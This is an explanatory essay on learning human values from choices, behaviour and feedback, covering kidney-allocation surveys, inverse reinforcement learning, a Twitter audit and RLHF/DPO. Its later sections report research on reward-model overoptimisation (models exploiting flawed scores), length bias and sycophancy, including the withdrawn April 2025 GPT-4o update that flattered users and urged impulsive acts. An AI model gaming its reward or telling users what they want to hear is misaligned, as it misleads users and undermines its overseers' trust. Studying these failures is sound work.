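The error in the weights was 14–24% of the largest possible error. The average losses were much smaller because slightly wrong weights usually still lead to the same choice of candidate. But the errors can be systematic. When people fell back on their most important attribute, it ended up with too much weight in 38 of 40 runs.

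Letting people report indecision also made learning faster. Flanigan and Si measured error as the sum of the differences between the true and estimated weights, which is at most 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, a procedure that used these reports got the error below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. Forced answers gave an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even from simulated people who followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Dropping the undecided answers was worse, at 0.34, because the cases people can't decide are not a random sample. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent added almost nothing to a plain "can't decide".

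When the surgeon reports being torn between A and B, the analyst learns that neither option's reasons outweigh the other's by much. A choice of B over A shows only that B's reasons outweigh A's, not by how much.

The size of the gain depends on people reporting their indecision honestly. The simulated people never misreported indifference, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option to avoid effort. They also acknowledge that the gain could be smaller with randomly chosen questions. At the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about most pairs, the idealised forced answers did better. The simulations are a good reason to try the option with real people, but they don't show that 25 questions would be enough.

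### Values that concern the whole rule

Some values can't be applied to one pair of patients at a time. Suppose patient C, who lives in the north, competes with patient D for a kidney. In another case, D competes with patient C′, who is identical to C but lives in the south. Two surgeons both think D would benefit slightly more from a transplant, but they give northern patients a small bonus, which puts C just ahead of D and leaves C′ just behind.

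The first surgeon has no other concerns. The second also believes that patients who differ only in region should get the same treatment, and gives this a weight of 0.8, leaving 0.2 for everything else. A rule has to decide both cases, so there are four possible rules. The third column shows the share of the two cases in which each rule makes the choice supported by the surgeons' other reasons.

| Rule's choices in the two cases | Equal treatment | Other reasons | Value to the second surgeon |
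|---|---|---|---|
| C and C′ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D and C′ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D and D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Now someone asks the second surgeon to choose between C and D, without mentioning the other case. Equal treatment is a reason to choose C if the rule would choose C′ in the other case, and a reason to choose D if it wouldn't. If the surgeon gives both possibilities equal weight, these reasons cancel and the small bonus for northern patients determines the choice. The same happens in the other case, so the second surgeon, like the first, chooses C over D and D over C′. A system fitted to their answers would give them both the second rule in the table. The first surgeon wants that rule, but the second would much rather have either of the rules that treat the regions alike.

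Flanigan and Si prove a general version of this. Suppose that, for every pair, half the possible ways of deciding the other cases make a priority favor one answer, and the other half make it favor the other by the same amount. Then any weight on that priority from 0 up to, but not including, 1 fits the answers equally well, no matter how many pairwise comparisons are made. The second surgeon's answers might be less consistent, because only weak reasons are left to decide them, but the analyst can't tell weak reasons from a noisy respondent. Knowing in advance that the surgeon might care about equal treatment doesn't help.

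Forced choices can show that someone's priorities aren't exactly balanced, but a standard model fitted to those choices can misrepresent them. Suppose someone wants 55% of kidneys to go to northern patients and 45% to southern patients. If there are two kidneys and each could go to either region, an even split comes closest to that target. But when each question covers only one kidney, the person will choose the north both times if they give equal weight to the two possibilities for the other kidney. This is because giving both kidneys to the south would miss the target by more than giving both to the north. A model fitted to these answers would then allocate every kidney to the north.

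Both results depend on how people deal with the cases that the question leaves out. A real surgeon who sees the two questions in a row may notice the connection and answer both the same way, and the answers would then reveal something about equal treatment. This is less likely in surveys with randomly generated patients, where near-identical pairs rarely appear together. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities and then using comparisons to estimate the weights, though they have not yet tested this. For priorities that balance exactly, the analyst still couldn't estimate the weight from comparisons and would also have to ask about whole rules.

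### When forcing a choice is reasonable

Forced choices are cheap to collect. Participants in the kidney interviews were paid at least $20 for about 45 minutes and covered three comparisons each, while surveys have collected 60 comparisons in a session. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to interviews when an analyst needs many answers from many people, but a weaker reason to force an answer, since a "can't decide" button adds almost nothing to the cost of a survey. The main risk of adding one is that people will press it to finish faster.

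Another defence of forced choices is that real decisions have to be made. If two patients need the only available kidney, letting it spoil is worse than giving it to either of them, and a forced answer shows how a person would act in that position. This defence is convincing when the system will face the same choice and can't hold a lottery or pass the case to someone else, but often it can do one of these. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees wanted AI used cautiously in kidney allocation, with substantial human oversight. A system that refers hard cases to people needs data on which cases people find hard.

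Language models may not express indecision on their own. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models released in 2024 and 2025 to choose who should get a kidney. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin flip. Further training on a small set of human decisions made them express it more often, but still not in the same pattern as people.

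The strongest defence of forced choices is that a simple model may predict well enough. In Cousins and colleagues' studies, a weighted sum did about as well as a model built to follow people's shortcuts, and in Flanigan and Si's simulations even distorted answers did little harm on average. That is enough for predicting the same person's choices in similar cases where mistakes are minor, but not if a rare bad decision would be serious or the system has to give the person's actual reasons. An accurate model could also still have the problem with equal treatment, because it could predict every one of the second surgeon's answers and yet recommend a rule that the surgeon rejects. To find that out, someone would have to show the surgeon how the rule treats both regions.

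## Inferring values from observed behaviour

Surveys and interviews take up people's time, whereas hospitals, map services and websites already hold large records of what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such records to find a reward function under which the behaviour makes sense. Unlike regression on past judgments, it accounts for the consequences of each action. A surgeon who turns down a usable kidney may be waiting for a better one, so a model that includes only the rejected kidney would misrepresent the decision.

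### The original formulation

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal. The analyst knows the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and what the person does in each state, so only the reward is unknown. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

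Call the person's usual action in each state a₁, and let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the person takes it. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. In this version the reward depends only on the state, so today's reward is the same whatever the person does. As Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a₁ is therefore optimal exactly when no other action leads to a better future on average. For every other action a, with transition matrix P_a, this means

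(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds. Every choice is equally good to someone who cares about nothing, so the all-zero reward fits any behaviour. So does any reward that is the same in every state.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by looking for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the preference for wide margins comes from the analyst, not the data. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a further objection from Brian Ziebart and colleagues that margin methods assume the person's behaviour is clearly best under a single reward function, while real behaviour is noisy and sometimes suboptimal.

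### Making better actions exponentially more likely

Ziebart and colleagues proposed the maximum-entropy model instead. They describe behaviour by features, such as the miles of motorway on a route, and consider every policy that would produce the same average features as the person's. From these they pick the policy with the highest entropy, which is the one that is least predictable in all other respects. The solution has a familiar form:

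P(action) = exp(Q of that action) / (sum of exp(Q) over all available actions),

where Q is an action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what it leads to. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to Q.

Suppose the surgeon is offered a kidney of fair quality for a patient and can accept it, wait for a better one or take the patient off the list. If these actions have Q-values of 2, 3 and 0, the surgeon chooses them with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those values, which are 7.4, 20.1 and 1. The surgeon therefore accepts 26% of the time, waits 70.5% of the time and removes the patient 3.5% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards, inferring values from observed choices. The surgeon waits 2.7 times as often as accepting, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so waiting must be worth about 1 more than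 accepting.

The method works on a large scale. In held-out data, Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes Pittsburgh taxi drivers took. Engineers at Google fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

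Choices reveal only differences between Q-values, and a Q-value combines present and future rewards. Suppose a surgeon who waits has a 60% chance of getting a good kidney in time, and the patient otherwise gets nothing. Ignoring discounting, the Q-value of waiting is the reward for waiting plus 0.6 times the reward for a good kidney. Many combinations of these two rewards give the same Q-value.

| Reward for waiting itself | Worth of a good kidney | Q of waiting at a 60% chance | Q of waiting at a 20% chance | How often the surgeon waits at a 20% chance |
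|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 71% |
| −3 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 4% |

The surgeon in the second row thinks that turning down a mediocre organ is right in itself, and the one in the third row hates to keep a patient waiting but prizes a good kidney. When the chance of a good kidney is 60%, all the surgeons behave the same way. If good kidneys become scarcer, they behave very differently, and a machine trained on the wrong row would make the wrong decisions.

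*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that an analyst can always fit the observed behaviour by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability and the value of the future to zero. For the surgeon, this gives −1.35 for accepting, −0.35 for waiting and −3.35 for removal. These rewards reproduce the behaviour perfectly but only restate the observed probabilities, so a good fit is no evidence that the analyst has found what the person values.

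For some purposes this doesn't matter. The same paper proves that any reward that fits will correctly measure how much better one policy is than another, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. In the example, every row puts waiting 1 point ahead of accepting when the chance is 60%. A route planner can therefore do well on the roads in its training data without recovering the drivers' true rewards.

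If circumstances will change, the analyst needs either more varied observations or an extra assumption. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, under the maximum-entropy model, the reward can be identified from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. Watching the surgeon at both the 60% and the 20% chance would distinguish the three rows. Economists often fix the reward of one reference action instead. Assuming that waiting has no reward of its own, for example, picks out the first row. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly and then fail when conditions change.

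### Wrong assumptions about error

The maximum-entropy model also assumes that people make worse mistakes less often. Suppose the surgeon really values waiting at 3 and accepting at 2, and always waits when rested but accepts every offer late at night. If 60% of offers arrive late at night, the surgeon accepts 60% of the time. An analyst who assumes the maximum-entropy model will conclude that accepting is worth 0.41 more than waiting, when it is actually worth 1 less. This is misspecification again, so more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

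In *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat an inaccurate response model as a separate difficulty from having several rewards that fit. Any method needs a response model, and they consider the real relationship between preferences and behaviour practically impossible to capture in full. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier result by Skalse and Abate that matches the example: the exponential model reliably identifies the best policies only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. It also cites a proof that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the response model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result and doesn't tell us how large the error usually is.

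One way to reduce the problem is to model people's limitations. The standard method assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future, but they seem to look only a limited way ahead, and further in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled this in 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Accuracy in predicting the next action rose from 55% to 65% for the pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for the drivers, but the inferred reward was consistent with the one the standard method found. The model predicts actions better mainly because it describes people's planning better, so the gain in accuracy is little evidence that the inferred reward is right.

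### Separating values from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no system, however clever, can work out both a person's mistakes and their values from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. Observers see only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner links the two.

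The surgeon who waits when rested and accepts when tired could be any of the following.

| Explanation | What the surgeon wants | How the surgeon chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The better kidney, at any hour | Well when rested, badly when tired |
| Fully rational | To wait by day and to accept at night | Always the best action |
| Anti-rational | To accept by day and to wait at night | Always the worst action |
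| No values | Nothing | By fixed habit |

All four predict the same actions, so observing this surgeon further, even in new situations, could not show which is right. But a machine should act differently depending on which explanation is true. If the surgeon is fully rational, the machine should keep accepting fair kidneys at night. If the surgeon is anti-rational, it should do the opposite of everything the surgeon does, and if the surgeon has no values, nothing the machine does matters. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result from related work that, whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

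Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why a preference for simple explanations, which scientists routinely use to dismiss absurd ones, does not rule out the last two explanations here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must be able to generate the surgeon's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The last three explanations come close to that minimum because each consists of the behaviour plus a short instruction such as "reward whatever the surgeon does" or "do this regardless of reward".

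The ordinary explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how tired the surgeon must be before an acceptance counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove this, but they argue for it by pointing out that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that some people change their minds about the Allais gambles after hearing an argument. A second result doesn't depend on this claim. If we reverse the reward in the ordinary explanation and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite.

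The argument is limited because program length depends on the programming language, and a language designed for the purpose could make the ordinary explanation the shortest. The theorem also doesn't show that inferring values is hopeless, since people do it all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable. Nobody seriously doubts that the surgeon prefers living patients to dead ones, because we know about people in general. A machine that has only the surgeon's record would need another source for that knowledge.

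### Three ways out

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume an upper limit on how far each of several imperfect people falls short of the best possible behaviour. Each limit rules out some rewards. If the people vary enough, the remaining rewards can come close to those that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the data behaves ideally. They also construct cases in which the maximum-entropy method stays wrong by a fixed amount while theirs becomes as accurate as desired. But the limits must be correct and must come from outside the data. A reward that is the same for every action also satisfies every limit, so they need another criterion to exclude it.

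Another approach uses cases where people's goals are known to learn how they err. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it can predict the reward behind new behaviour. The method doesn't need a theory of human error, and the behaviour can even be a gesture that points out a goal without achieving it. It scored close to the maximum on an existing benchmark of flawed behaviour and worked on simulated robot tasks. However, the new behaviour must be of the same kind as the training examples. Researchers can assign the goal of a robot task, but they can't look up a surgeon's true values, so they would have to assume that surgeons pursuing their own aims make the same sorts of mistakes as people pursuing assigned ones.

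A third option is to combine different kinds of evidence. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each demonstration or comparison as a constraint and keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them. If several rewards remain, it minimises the worst-case loss across them, as the regret method for choosing survey questions does.

Suppose the chance of a good kidney has fallen to 20% and its worth could be anything from 0 to 10. Given the surgeon's earlier behaviour, waiting is worth between 3 and −1, compared with 2 for accepting. Accepting is at most 1 point worse than waiting, while waiting could be 3 points worse than accepting, so the cautious choice is to accept. If the surgeon also says that a good kidney is worth at least twice as much as a fair one, it must be worth at least 4. Waiting is then worth at most 1.4, so accepting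 is better under every remaining reward.

This works well when several rewards fit the same behaviour, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the surgeon's statement is also behaviour. The statement counts as evidence only if the analyst assumes that the surgeon is sincere and understands the question, because an anti-rational surgeon would say the same thing and mean the reverse. This assumption is very reasonable, and most people would accept it more readily than an exact formula for errors. Extra evidence therefore helps most when it lets the analyst replace a doubtful assumption with a safer one.

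### Mistakes of fact

A person can have sensible values, choose well and still do the wrong thing because of a false belief. Suppose waiting has no reward of its own and the surgeon's behaviour again implies that it is worth 3. That fits a surgeon who values a good kidney at 5 and believes there is a 60% chance of getting one, but it also fits one who values it at 15 and believes the chance is 20%. If the true chance is 20%, the first surgeon is mistaken and would want a machine to accept the fair kidney, while the second would want it to wait.

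Since the 1980s, economists in a field called dynamic discrete choice have used people's decisions over time to estimate what they want. Rawat and Rust show that the field's standard model gives the same choice probabilities as the maximum-entropy model used in machine learning. The economic model assumes that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random only because they know things the researcher doesn't. The machine-learning model instead adds a reward for being unpredictable. The data fit both explanations equally well, but the difference matters when building a machine that learns from a surgeon, because the machine should learn from what the surgeon noticed without copying the surgeon's lapses.

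Behaviour alone can't reveal a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor all at once. With ten states and three actions, Rawat and Rust's formula gives 321 unknown quantities, while complete knowledge of the person's behaviour provides only 20 numbers. Economists usually supply the missing information by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from recorded events, without estimating any probabilities, implicitly rely on the same assumption.

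Behaviour can also reveal beliefs, if the reward is known. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues studied professional tennis players, who can be assumed to want to win. The researchers inferred what the players believed about their chances from where they aimed their serves, with some restrictions on the form those beliefs could take. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. Most people's aims, including a surgeon's, are less clear than a tennis player's, so a designer would do better to ask the surgeon directly how likely a good kidney is.

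Models with strong assumptions can still make good predictions. Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin, who fitted such a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is better evidence for the model than a close fit to past behaviour, because it was tested under conditions it had not been fitted to.

### People who are still learning what they like

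A person may also be mistaken about their own tastes. Someone new to a film service might watch comedies and documentaries for weeks before finding that they enjoy thrillers most, and a system that assumed their early choices showed what they liked most would recommend the wrong films. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can learn from such a person without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

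How much an observer can infer from a viewer's choices depends on how the viewer learns. One model assumes only that the viewer's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer who always predicts that the viewer's latest choice is their favorite will then, over time, do almost as well as the viewer at finding the best option. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee accurate estimates of how much the viewer likes the other options. For example, someone who settles on thrillers and never watches anything else gives no further evidence of whether they prefer comedies or documentaries.

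The other model assumes that the viewer keeps choosing each film with a probability that grows exponentially with how much they expect to enjoy it, and that these expectations become accurate over time. The viewer therefore still watches second-best films now and then, and the observer can infer the relative appeal of every film from how often the viewer chooses it. If the viewer's mistakes follow this pattern, the observer learns more from a viewer who keeps making them than from one who learns to avoid them. Both models also assume that the viewer's tastes are fixed, so watching thrillers doesn't create a taste for them.

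### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Social media companies make a cruder version of the same inference when they rank posts by how likely a user is to like, share or reply to them. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and used a browser extension to collect about ten tweets from the top of each person's personalised timeline. They also collected about ten that each person would have seen if Twitter had shown the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

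Among the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological timeline. Participants said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer these tweets to the chronological ones, although they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across all topics. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics, where people may reply to a post because it annoys them.

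The audit compared two timelines and did not measure what each participant clicked on, so it shows the combined effect of Twitter's ranking system, not the error in any single inference. Participants may also have given answers that flattered themselves, since saying one doesn't want angry posts is easier than scrolling past them. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the collected tweets by the participants' own answers. This reduced anger and hostility but tended to favour posts that people already agreed with.

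## Training AI systems on human feedback

A language model writes its own answers, so developers can use people's reactions to change what it writes, whereas Twitter's algorithm could only rank existing posts. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

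Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, used the method to teach software to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with people comparing short video clips of its attempts. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of a text rather than to do what a user asks. They retrained it using comparisons of answers to prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models, and called the retrained models InstructGPT. Their raters found that InstructGPT's answers were more appropriate than GPT-3's and followed explicit constraints more reliably.

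### The steps of RLHF

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard procedure. It starts with a language model that has already practised on examples of good answers. The developer gives it a prompt x and samples two answers, and a person picks the better one. Call the winner y_w and the loser y_l. The reward model r is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises

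loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. The fitting method is the same as in the kidney surveys, except that nobody chooses the attributes. The network works out for itself which features of an answer predict people's choices.

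In the last step, the developer trains the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π is the language model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy of it from before this step. The KL divergence measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, averaged over the answers that π gives. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

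Suppose a transplant patient who feels well asks a chatbot to confirm that it's safe to stop taking anti-rejection drugs. The starting model corrects the patient 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time, but the reward model mistakenly scores agreement 1 point higher. The best trade-off between reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight on the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

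| Penalty weight β | Chance of agreeing | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 1.27 |

So the same small error in the reward model can do little harm or a great deal, depending on how hard the developer pushes.

### Removing the separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same target without fitting a reward model first. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the rule used in the table, which they write as

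π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the RLHF objective, which then becomes −β × KL(π, π*) + β log Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Solving the rule for the reward gives

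r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss leaves

loss = −average of log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The formula uses only probabilities that the language model itself can compute, so the developer can train it directly on the recorded comparisons. These probabilities still encode the reward, as the chatbot example shows. With β at 1, the log of the probability ratio is 0.70 for agreeing and −0.30 for correcting, which is the same 1-point difference as in the reward model's scores.

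DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, which limits what comparisons can identify. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A comparison therefore can't show whether both answers are dangerous or both are excellent.

### Mixing human, AI and automatic rewards

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models on ideal answers from people or existing models, and then on several reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like them. OpenAI acknowledges that how it weights these signals shapes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't give the weights.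 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data.

For mathematics and code, developers can often have a program check the answer, for instance by running tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train large reasoning models after their initial training. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in Mellum2's reinforcement learning data had an answer that a program could check, which let the developers avoid a separate reward model whose noise might have dominated training. Open-ended conversation has no such check, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) associates it with learned reward models and with DPO and its variants.

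AI systems can also replace the human raters. For example, a language model can compare answers using instructions written by people. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a shift towards AI judges that score answers against weighted rubrics (lists of written criteria) in fields without a checkable truth. Human judgment still enters through the criteria and the feedback that trained the judge.

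### Optimising against a fitted score

During training, a language model can change its answers almost without limit, so if the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training will move the language model towards it. This differs from a model of the surgeon's priorities, which scores whichever patients are on the waiting list, because patients can't change their circumstances to take advantage of its errors.

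Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with the mildest version of this problem. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. A high score then usually reflects both quality and noise. On average, the share of a score's distance above the mean that comes from quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer scoring 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. Under these assumptions, more optimisation still always improves average quality, so if quality falls, the reward model's errors must be more systematic than this noise.

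Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a reward model. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest.

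The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the large model's scores well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

This β is unrelated to the penalty weight. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

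Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. The KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and gave no better result at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

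Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. In their theoretical model, answers have normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain in quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms in the minimum limit each other. Once K exceeds the logarithm, pushing harder can't add anything, because the developer doesn't know enough about which answers are good. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the expected best of many random draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

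Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and the test couldn't distinguish between the two, but a straight line in M explained only 57%. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%. When they made the labels noisy by drawing them at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed a third of them, √log M still explained about 95% of the variation.

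Overoptimization also occurs with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, so removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern in training on rubric scores. On a medical test that differed from the training tasks, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used for training kept rising to 72%.

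These experiments probably understate the difficulty of learning from human feedback. Their judge is a fixed model or a consistent formula, and its ratings define what counts as good. When people are the judges, a system can match their choices perfectly and still learn something they would regret.

### Errors that come from the raters

Haste is one source of such errors. Christiano and colleagues' figures work out to under four seconds per comparison. That may be enough time to see which simulated robot is moving better, but it is too short to check a medical answer. A rater who can't check the answer has to rely on signs such as length, a confident tone and whether it sounds right.

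If raters prefer long answers to equally good short ones, length becomes part of the reward, and more ratings from the same people won't remove this bias. The study of DPO-type methods found that language models learn to rely on length, particularly smaller models and those kept close to their starting point. AI judges have similar weaknesses, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* lists biases involving length, the order of the answers, the wording of the prompt and a judge's own outputs.

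Raters can also favour answers that agree with the user. This encourages sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, report earlier findings by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. They suggest this may be because agreement can feel supportive or because the rater shares the user's misconception.

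They prove that training makes sycophancy more common when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards, as in the chatbot example. Light training makes it more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if they have a lower one. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, that difference in average reward equals the average log odds that they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This average can be negative even if raters favor agreement in most kinds of pair. For example, if they chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine of ten equally common kinds of pair and 5% of the time in the tenth, the average would be slightly negative, and light training would reduce sycophancy.

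Shapira and colleagues checked public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models scored agreement higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common as the number of answers grew, and on the others it made sycophancy less common. The reward models therefore favoured the truth on most questions, but their errors on the rest are serious because training reinforces the answers they score highly.

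Human comparisons aren't the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, ranging from those not yet trained on examples or preferences to final releases. Even the earliest versions shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and did so more if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But it was mostly later versions that dropped a correct answer after an objection such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Released models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they had been least certain. Where they had been most certain, they dropped 6–52%, depending on the model, while the earliest versions dropped almost none.

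But the habit was already present after training on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in one family of models, Tülu 3, but in another, OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. The main tests used fairly small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions without any reasoning, but the results still make it hard to attribute the habit to RLHF alone.

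### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

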